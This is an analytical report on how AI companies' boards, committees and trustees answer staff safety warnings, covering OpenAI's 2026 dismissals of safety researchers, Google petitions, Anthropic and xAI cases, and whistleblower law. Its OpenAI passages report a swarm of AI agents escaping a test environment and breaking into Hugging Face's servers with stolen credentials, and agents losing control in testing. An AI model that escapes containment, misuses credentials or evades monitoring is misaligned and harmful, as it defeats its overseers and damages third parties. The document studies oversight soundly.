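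Neither attorney general had chosen or praised Altman, so they had no past endorsement to defend. They could also judge for themselves the main objection, that the plan would take control away from a charity. This was a legal question they could answer from documents OpenAI had to give them, without interpreting test results.

The other advantage was that OpenAI needed their cooperation. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made billions of dollars of its funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025, and an attorney general who went to court could easily have delayed it past that date. Delay therefore hurt the executives and helped the dissenters, whereas when staff object to a model's release, the release goes ahead if the overseers do nothing.

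OpenAI also had some leverage. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that its executives had discussed leaving California if the state proved too obstructive. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and it promised to stay as part of the agreement. A state official could reasonably value that promise for its effect on jobs and taxes, but it did nothing for the charity's mission. Valuing it for that reason is a mild form of the concern for the local economy that seems to have made state bank examiners lenient.

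The agreement also moved much of the oversight back inside OpenAI. The attorneys general do not test models, so they depend on the Safety and Security Committee to stop a dangerous launch, and on someone telling them if it does not. They can investigate afterwards. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in autumn 2026 as part of an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents.

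### The dismissals of 2026

The worst of those incidents came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Months earlier, according to The New York Times, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of Congress repeated this account in a letter to Altman, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered earlier questions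 from Casar, who led the letter. If the warnings never got past the executives, the Safety and Security Committee lacked the information it needed to take a side.

After the break-in, OpenAI gave two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate it. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, who helped run its programme of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

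Each of the three gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that he had lost the company's trust because of how he communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow the models' reasoning and catch misbehaviour.

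Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues said she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. They wrote that she still had it when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that she told the executive within minutes. They also denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's models and mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo that nobody had raised with them.

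OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published details of any violation. Constantin reported that OpenAI had inspected the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used auto-deleting messages on Signal, a messaging app, to talk with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time. The setting does not show what they discussed, and it makes it harder for either side to prove anything. Sutskever had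 taken the same precaution with his memo in 2023.

The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had talked to METR, which an employer could fairly describe as an objection to how he handled information. He did not claim that the company had dismissed him for a warning. He and OpenAI disagree about whether he broke a rule that existed at the time. He and his co-authors wrote that the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

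The fact that all three worked on safety also proves little. Even if OpenAI enforced its information rules impartially, it would dismiss safety researchers more often, because staff who talk to outside investigators every day have far more chances to break those rules than someone who only writes code. But a company that wanted to get rid of awkward researchers could use the same rules to do it, and its public statement would read much the same.

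Better evidence should exist inside the company. If Wang made the request to the IT department, it has a date on it. The executive will know when she reported the email. Someone could compare the written policy on outside evaluators with Korbak's messages to METR, and find out whether OpenAI had disciplined other people for similar behaviour. Balesni said he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, so at least some directors could check part of his account from memory. An overseer with access to company records could probably settle much of this in a week.

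### Whether any committee answered

Korbak and colleagues published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council on 8 October. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public reply from any of the three and no public sign of an inquiry. They may have replied or begun investigating privately.

The three researchers had bypassed the executives and written to the overseers, but management quickly answered instead. In a memo to staff the day before the letter became public, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, according to NPR.

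OpenAI could easily agree to what the researchers asked for. They wanted it to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to maintain an open culture with clear rules on outside contacts. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals, so OpenAI could accept every recommendation without reconsidering its decision to dismiss them. It did admit embedded assessors in November, but Altman had promised that in September, before the dismissals, so the letter deserves little credit. OpenAI would have found it harder to satisfy with a memo a request that the committee review the three cases and report by a certain date.

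The committee's silence may have ordinary explanations. Management normally handles dismissals, and the committee may have decided that these fell outside its remit. Lawyers also tend to advise directors against discussing dismissals in public when a lawsuit is possible. Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who thought that the law did not protect the researchers' alleged disclosures to private organisations and probably should not, although he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly.

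The committee has reason to look into the matter even if every dismissal was justified, because it relies on staff to tell it or outside evaluators when a safeguard is failing. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If many of her former colleagues believed her, the committee would hear less from them. It could measure that effect with a confidential survey, without ruling on anyone's conduct.

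None of the three explanations accounts for the silence well. Capture seems unlikely on a committee that had just added a critic as public as Christiano. No member is publicly known to have approved the dismissals beforehand, so the committee has no obvious decision to defend. It also has the right to ask for the records. Christiano may have had to recuse himself from a dispute about contacts with METR, because METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. He may also be the director best placed to judge whether those contacts were reasonable.

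The 20 Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, asking among other things what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The deadline for answers was 13 November, but none appears to be public so far.

The researchers had much less leverage than the staff of 2023 because they had already lost their jobs and did not ask anyone to resign in sympathy. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so many people there shared some of their worries, but signing a letter about the industry is a much smaller step than threatening to leave over three colleagues. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ended their own letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

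### The episodes side by side

The 2023 petition is hard to place on the scale of responses because the employees were objecting to a decision by the overseers themselves. The table therefore lists it separately from the complaints that led to Altman's removal.

| Episode | Who dissented | Leverage | What the overseers could verify alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about Altman, 2023 | Sutskever, Murati and, by the former directors' account, other senior leaders | Sutskever's own vote on the board | Their own dealings with Altman, but few of the complaints from staff | Reversal: the board removed him |
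| Petition for Altman's return, 2023 | 747 of about 770 employees | A believable threat to move to Microsoft | The number of signatures, but not how many people would really leave | The board reversed its own decision |
| WilmerHale review and the directors' reply, 2024 | Toner and McCauley, relaying staff complaints | Publicity only | Most of it, through interviews and 30,000 documents | Reasoned refusal, with few of the reasons published |
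| Restructuring, 2025 | Ten former employees, with outside experts | Little of their own, but the attorneys general could delay a deal that OpenAI needed | The legal effect of the plan, from OpenAI's documents | Partial concession |
| Dismissals, 2026 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Publicity only | Policies, IT requests and company messages, but not deleted Signal chats | No public reply from the committees by early December 2026; the dismissals stand |

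## Staff petitions and alarms at Google, Anthropic and xAI

In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board gave way. Few employees have that much leverage. At Google, a petition signed by about 5% of the workforce helped end a military contract in 2018, but petitions against later military work failed.

### Project Maven

In 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. The following April, The New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,000 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work at once and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

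On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek another contract when the current one ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, or on surveillance that broke international norms. The concession was partial, since the principles allowed other military work and Google finished the existing contract.

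The petition probably did change the decision. Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. The concession was also fairly cheap. Greene had put the contract's value at $9 million, and if replacing an AI engineer cost $500,000, losing 40 would have cost Google $20 million. But internal emails published later showed that executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year, so they may have given up more than Greene's figure suggests. The contract was also about to expire, so Google could concede by not renewing it.

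Alphabet's board appears to have taken no public part in the dispute over Maven. The employees had written to Pichai, but he and Greene were both Alphabet directors, as were the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The founders' special shares gave them just over half the shareholder votes. According to The New York Times, Brin told staff that he had discussed Maven at length with Page and Pichai, and that he thought it better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies and not only with national defence contractors.

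The other directors could hardly have overruled these four, so staff had little to gain by appealing to the board, and nobody else was likely to stop the executives once they wanted to end the dispute. That November, about 20,000 staff walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board. Google stopped forcing harassment claims into private arbitration, but it did not create the seat.

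### Why later petitions failed

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, The Guardian published a letter, supported by more than 90 people at Google and 300 at Amazon, that called on both companies to pull out. Google kept the contract, which it said did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work. In April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 employees over the sit-ins, saying they had disrupted the workplace.

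The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter against military use of its technology. They also asked for a new governance body to prevent such use. Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. DeepMind's own leaders had once sought a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

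The signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind, almost the same share of Google's workforce that had opposed Maven, so a lower share of signatures does not explain why their letter failed. The Nimbus petition was much smaller, but the contract was much more valuable. If Google's share of Nimbus was half, the $20 million cost of losing 40 engineers would be about 3% of it. An Israeli finance ministry official had also said that the contract's terms prevented the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott, which would have made it hard for executives to give staff what they wanted.

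Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, which probably made ordinary employees more cautious about quitting. The cuts explain less about DeepMind, whose researchers had plenty of other offers. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, which gave Google more reason to think a competitor would take any contract it refused. These changes all happened within a few years, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

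In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Staff had won that pledge in 2018, but executives could withdraw it and no outside body could enforce it. The former OpenAI employees who went to the attorneys general in 2025 got less than they wanted, but the concessions they won were written into an agreement with a state.

Google's leaders could reasonably argue that these petitions were about values. Engineers know better than directors whether a model works, but not whether an army should have it. The company mainly learned from the signatures what its staff would tolerate.

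Some of Google's dissenters had special knowledge. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has published case studies of two. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned in 2018 over Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that most of his colleagues had learned about from the press. Google later told the US Senate that it had ended the project, although politicians had also been pressing it to do so. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI, left in 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a protest letter, and Google changed some internal policies, but she did not return.

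### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

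Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that choice alone.

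Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said he thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI reliably do what people intend.

So the usual gap in information was mostly absent. Anthropic's leaders did not need to learn from a resignation that AI might be catastrophic. They warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in their own prospectus, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Coxon and the company disagreed about how to respond to those risks.

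Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic carries on. If it stopped, the chance might rise to 11% because a less careful competitor took its place, or fall to 8% because everyone else felt less hurried. A director could accept Hubinger's estimate and still not know which outcome is more likely. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence of how competitors would behave. He also had not asked Anthropic to reverse a particular decision, such as the release of one model, and directors or trustees could have taken up that kind of request more easily.

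There appears to be no public account of what, if anything, Coxon raised inside the company before he left, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic's overseers ignored him. MPR News reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment and that Coxon did not reply. Hubinger was giving his own opinion. In November an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center", but this was part of a general comment on its culture, not an answer to Coxon's argument.

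Hubinger's post at least suggests that a senior employee could criticise Anthropic's position in public. But he was sharing an opinion, not confidential test results, so his post is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who passed information to an outside evaluator. Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five sources cannot show how widespread the strain is, but now that the company has more than 5,000 employees, it can no longer rely on everyone knowing a founder.

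Politicians reacted faster than the company did. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited Coxon with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. This probably overstates Coxon's role, since senators seldom negotiate a bill in four days.

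Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress himself. He was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker had invited AI whistleblowers to address members while the council considered its own AI bills. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon addressed a protest outside the company's headquarters.

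### What is public about the trust and staff concerns

Anthropic describes three main channels for staff with safety concerns. None of them, as described, leads to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would seem a natural place for someone like Coxon to go. The channels are an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that Anthropic's models need as they become more capable.

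Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is part of management. Reports about the officer could go to directors, which is sensible. But the process is less useful for an employee who thinks the officer has made an honest mistake, because the officer then assesses the complaint.

Anthropic consults the trustees about changes to the policy and gives them some information before a release, including reports on what a model can do and on its safeguards. But staff write these reports for management, so they may leave out doubts that an executive has dismissed. To learn of such doubts, a trustee would have to ask whether anyone who worked on the tests disagreed with the conclusion.

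The trustees can also comment publicly in a two-page commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in what the company says will be an annual series. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The company's assessment has five headings, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. None is about how the company handles objections from its own staff.

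Apart from that commentary, the trustees appear to have published no response to Coxon, and there appears to be no public count of the staff concerns that have reached them. They may have questioned executives privately, met Coxon's former colleagues, or done nothing, and outsiders have little way to tell.

The trust's legal form makes this hard to fix from outside. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the trust agreement is not public and that the trust need not make public filings. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque but says it can stop company decisions. The latter claim seems too strong given the limits in Anthropic's filing, unless it refers to pressure through the directors the trust elects.

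Even that pressure depends on filling the trust's board seats. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, according to loops, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. If a staff warning had split the two groups, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on a complaint about his own company's work. The vacancy therefore affected the answer to a question Stokel-Walker (2026) raises in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, which is who actually gets to say no when commercial interests and the mission conflict.

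### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, had no equivalent of the trust to write to. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he is suing the company in California. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing its Grok chatbot. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

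These allegations come from a complaint, which gives only one side. An employer may have an ordinary reason for dismissing someone who has raised concerns. The timing suggests retaliation if the people who dismissed Kim knew about the presentation, but much less so if they had decided before anyone scheduled it. Emails and calendar entries should show which, and a lawsuit may force xAI to produce them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed a year later, have so far relied on publicity instead.

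Some months after Kim left, people used Grok on a large scale to make fake images of real people undressed. This makes his general complaint more believable but does not show that he had warned about that misuse specifically. European regulators opened investigations in January 2026 and xAI restricted the image tool, so outsiders did secure a change, but only after the harm had occurred.

AIWI, citing other reported disclosures, says xAI had a safety organisation of two or three people for most of 2025. It also says the safety team raised concerns internally about staff's exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. Musk controlled the company, and it had no publicly known safety committee with the power to halt a release. An employee whose manager rejected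 a warning could appeal mainly to other people who answered to Musk.

"Capture" is almost too weak a word for this arrangement, because a board can be captured only if someone meant it to be independent. An employee in this position has to persuade the owner or go outside the company, where the case becomes public and the company's lawyers take over.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that society might need a way to buy time.

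The signatories did not ask any board to act, which makes sense if each company is willing to slow down only when the others do. OpenAI's directors can delay only OpenAI's next model, while a government may be able to delay both that model and Google's. The letter is therefore a poor test of whether boards listen to staff.

The employee letter calling for an AI slowdown was not obviously dissent, because many of the leaders whose decisions it might have challenged had signed or endorsed it within a day. According to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. Sam Altman said in a podcast the same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI agreed with the idea and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement".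 Meta declined to comment.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed him. Executives and staff were most likely already moving in the same direction, so this is weak evidence that the petition succeeded. The executives had seen the same frightening incidents as their staff, and Altman was talking about pacing before he could have seen much of the public reaction.

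The letter may still have helped. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started another AI company, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This counters pluralistic ignorance across the industry. An executive who privately wants to slow down but assumes that competitors would refuse can now see that a competitor's chief scientist wants the option too.

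An executive who endorses tools that do not yet exist also gives up nothing that quarter. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Doing that, or delaying a launch, would be a better sign of commitment. Until then, staff at these companies can agree with their chief executive about pacing in general and still lose every argument about a particular model.

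### Patterns in 22 published cases

AIWI has the most useful collection of individual cases. It searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then focused on cases about AI safety or the companies building the most advanced models, and had published 22 by March 2026. Six are about named people, including Poulson and Gebru. The other 16 summarise anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026.

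AIWI used already public information and asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies, though not all replied. It did not contact the companies. The collection is therefore a good guide to what insiders alleged and what happened next, but a weaker guide to whether they were right.

Four of the six named people first raised their concerns internally, and all six eventually took them outside their companies. AIWI could not have found problems that a manager or board quietly fixed, so these cases do not show that internal reports usually fail.

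AIWI counts all six named cases as having affected the company, but it treats public and regulatory scrutiny as an effect, so nearly any case that becomes well known would qualify. A stricter test is whether a product or project changed, which happened in three of the six. Google ended Dragonfly, Microsoft changed an image generator, and Tesla recalled two million vehicles. The Tesla recall is a doubtful example, because American regulators had been investigating the company's driver-assistance software since 2021, well before the press published documents leaked by the whistleblower Lukasz Krupski.

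The Microsoft case comes closest to a test of how a board responds to internal dissent. Shane Jones, an engineer, found that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He reported it internally, and in March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's directors, asking a board committee to review how the company handled such reports. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. The directors do not appear to have replied in public, so the change may have been management's response to bad publicity. Although Jones had gone over management's head, he still worked at Microsoft when AIWI wrote up the case.

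OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those counts depend on how many people work at each company, how willing they are to talk and how closely journalists follow it, so they can't be used to rank the companies by safety. A company that frightened its staff into silence would have a low count. AIWI also reports that OpenAI built a tool to identify which employees had access to leaked information. This could reduce the number of future cases without solving any of the problems behind them.

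Three of the anonymous cases, including one at Anthropic and one at xAI, concerned military or government use, and in each, people raised concerns only after the contract or deployment was under way. Google's staff also learned of Maven after the work began, but they were lucky that the contract had an expiry date. Once a company has signed a long contract, its directors must weigh the cost of breaking it as well as the merits of the objection. Staff who hear about the contract from the news have missed the time when the company could have withdrawn at the least cost.

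## Legal duties to hear warnings and protections for those who give them

Under Delaware law's duty of oversight, directors must set up a system for hearing about serious problems and must not knowingly ignore serious warnings. They have no general duty to answer a letter from a worried engineer. Other laws protect some employees who give such warnings. Both kinds of law work less well when a warning is about something lawful, as many warnings about AI are.

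### How the duty of oversight developed

Caremark, a health-care company, had to pay about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and that such a claim would be among the hardest in company law to win.

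The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they consciously fail to monitor the one they have. AmSouth had a system, so the shareholders who sued the directors lost. The court also placed oversight within the duty of loyalty, so a plaintiff must prove bad faith. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

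For years almost every such claim failed. One survived in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had food safety procedures, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, as Atkins and Lockwood describe in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The complaint alleged that Blue Bell's managers chose whether their reports to the board covered food safety, and the court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business (JD Supra). Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) points out that complying with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

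The court also doubted the independence of one director, W.J. Rankin. According to Midpage, the family that ran Blue Bell had promoted him over a career of several decades, and a local fundraising campaign had led to a building being named after him. The judges considered a kind of personal obligation that official definitions of independence tend not to cover.

In 2021 another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no way for employees' safety complaints to reach it, and that after the first crash it accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsman for employees.

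A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers (senior executives). The case involved the head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored sexual harassment. Officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. An executive who knowingly suppresses a safety warning may therefore breach a duty to the company, even if the directors never hear of the warning.

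### What a recorded warning changes

Most oversight claims still fail. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must usually show that at least half the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The shareholder must show this with specific facts, before they can question witnesses. The facts must also suggest that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags (Goodwin, 2019). Even a poor reporting system is usually enough to defeat the claim.

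A written warning removes the defence of ignorance. Shareholders can ask to inspect company records before they sue, but since 2025 Delaware law has mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders are therefore much more likely to find a warning that reached the board than one in an executive's inbox.

The director must then respond to the warning, but the law does not require the response to be a good one. A judge ruled that McDonald's officers had a duty of oversight, then weeks later dismissed the claims against its directors. The directors had known about the harassment, but they had hired consultants, revised policies and supported new training. A board that orders a serious review of an AI model and then backs the chief executive is probably almost as safe in court as one that stops the launch, because the business judgment rule protects its choice.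 The duty gives boards a reason to give a procedural reply or a reasoned refusal instead of staying silent, but little reason to do more.

It also matters whether the company broke the law. In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, discovered that hackers had used its product to reach thousands of customers. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. A Delaware judge still dismissed the claim against the directors in 2022, partly because they had not allowed the company to break any law. He treated weak security as a business risk. Blue Bell, by contrast, had food safety laws to obey. An AI company that lawfully releases a dangerous model may be closer to SolarWinds.

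### Public benefit corporations and harm to outsiders

Damages for a breach of the duty go to the company and reflect the company's losses. Suppose skipping a safety test saves $100 million and creates a 1% chance of an accident that causes $20 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $2 billion. The expected cost is $200 million in total but only $20 million to the company. A director who considered only the company's finances would skip the test. But this calculation would be no defence if a statute required the test, because Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law for profit.

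Directors of a public benefit corporation may count the other $180 million, but Delaware's statute gives outsiders no claim of their own against directors who don't. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million of shares in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balanced the different interests. Anthropic's stock market listing has therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. The OpenAI Foundation also holds enough shares to sue OpenAI Group's directors, but it would mostly be suing people who sit on its own board.

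The public purpose should at least help a plaintiff show that safety is central to the business. Anthropic would struggle to call catastrophic risk a side issue after warning investors about it in its prospectus. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions the most important concession in the restructuring. Under that rule, a director could not cite the cost of a delay to shareholders as a reason to ignore a warning. No Delaware court appears to have tested either argument against the directors of an AI company.

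### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

The special protections in California's AI law cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A product engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill at a late stage and cut the maximum fine for breaking its safety rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" fairly describes the protection contractors get, but seems too strong for the safety staff who do qualify.

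One of the two things a covered employee may report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

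The other, which may prove more useful, is a breach of SB 53 itself. The Act requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises a test in its framework and managers skip it, an employee can report that as a breach of state law without having to show that 50 people might die. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

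SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not protect what Tomek Korbak told METR.

The same large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This quarterly sharing could make it much harder for directors to claim that they never heard a warning, a point on which many oversight claims fail.

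But a report filed the day after one quarterly update could reach the directors three months later, after the model is on sale. SB 53 does not require the directors to reply. It also does not require Anthropic to show the reports to its trustees, because they are not directors. Zico Kolter is not a director of OpenAI Group, but his right to see the board's safety information should cover the reports.

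The legal standard in retaliation suits is generous to employees, at least on paper. An employee must show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

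### Use of the law since January 2026

There is little public sign that anyone has used the staff protections. No known lawsuit relies on them, and Devin Kim's lawsuit could not easily do so because xAI dismissed him before the Act took effect. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and his first annual summary of them is not due until 2027, so it is unclear whether the protections are working.

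Outsiders have tried to use the rest of the Act. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported one such attempt, a watchdog's accusation about a model that OpenAI released in February. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

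The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. SB 53 would not necessarily have required the company to report them. The Act treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though an incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. An employee may therefore be the only person likely to tell the state about a near miss.

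An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees outside the Act's narrow definition when they report lawbreaking. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, an article by the law firm BAMLawCA, describes the section as also covering threats to public health or safety. That looks too broad, since the legislature's summary mentions only violations of law.

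### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths that the danger must threaten. According to *S. 1792*, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. The page showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced.

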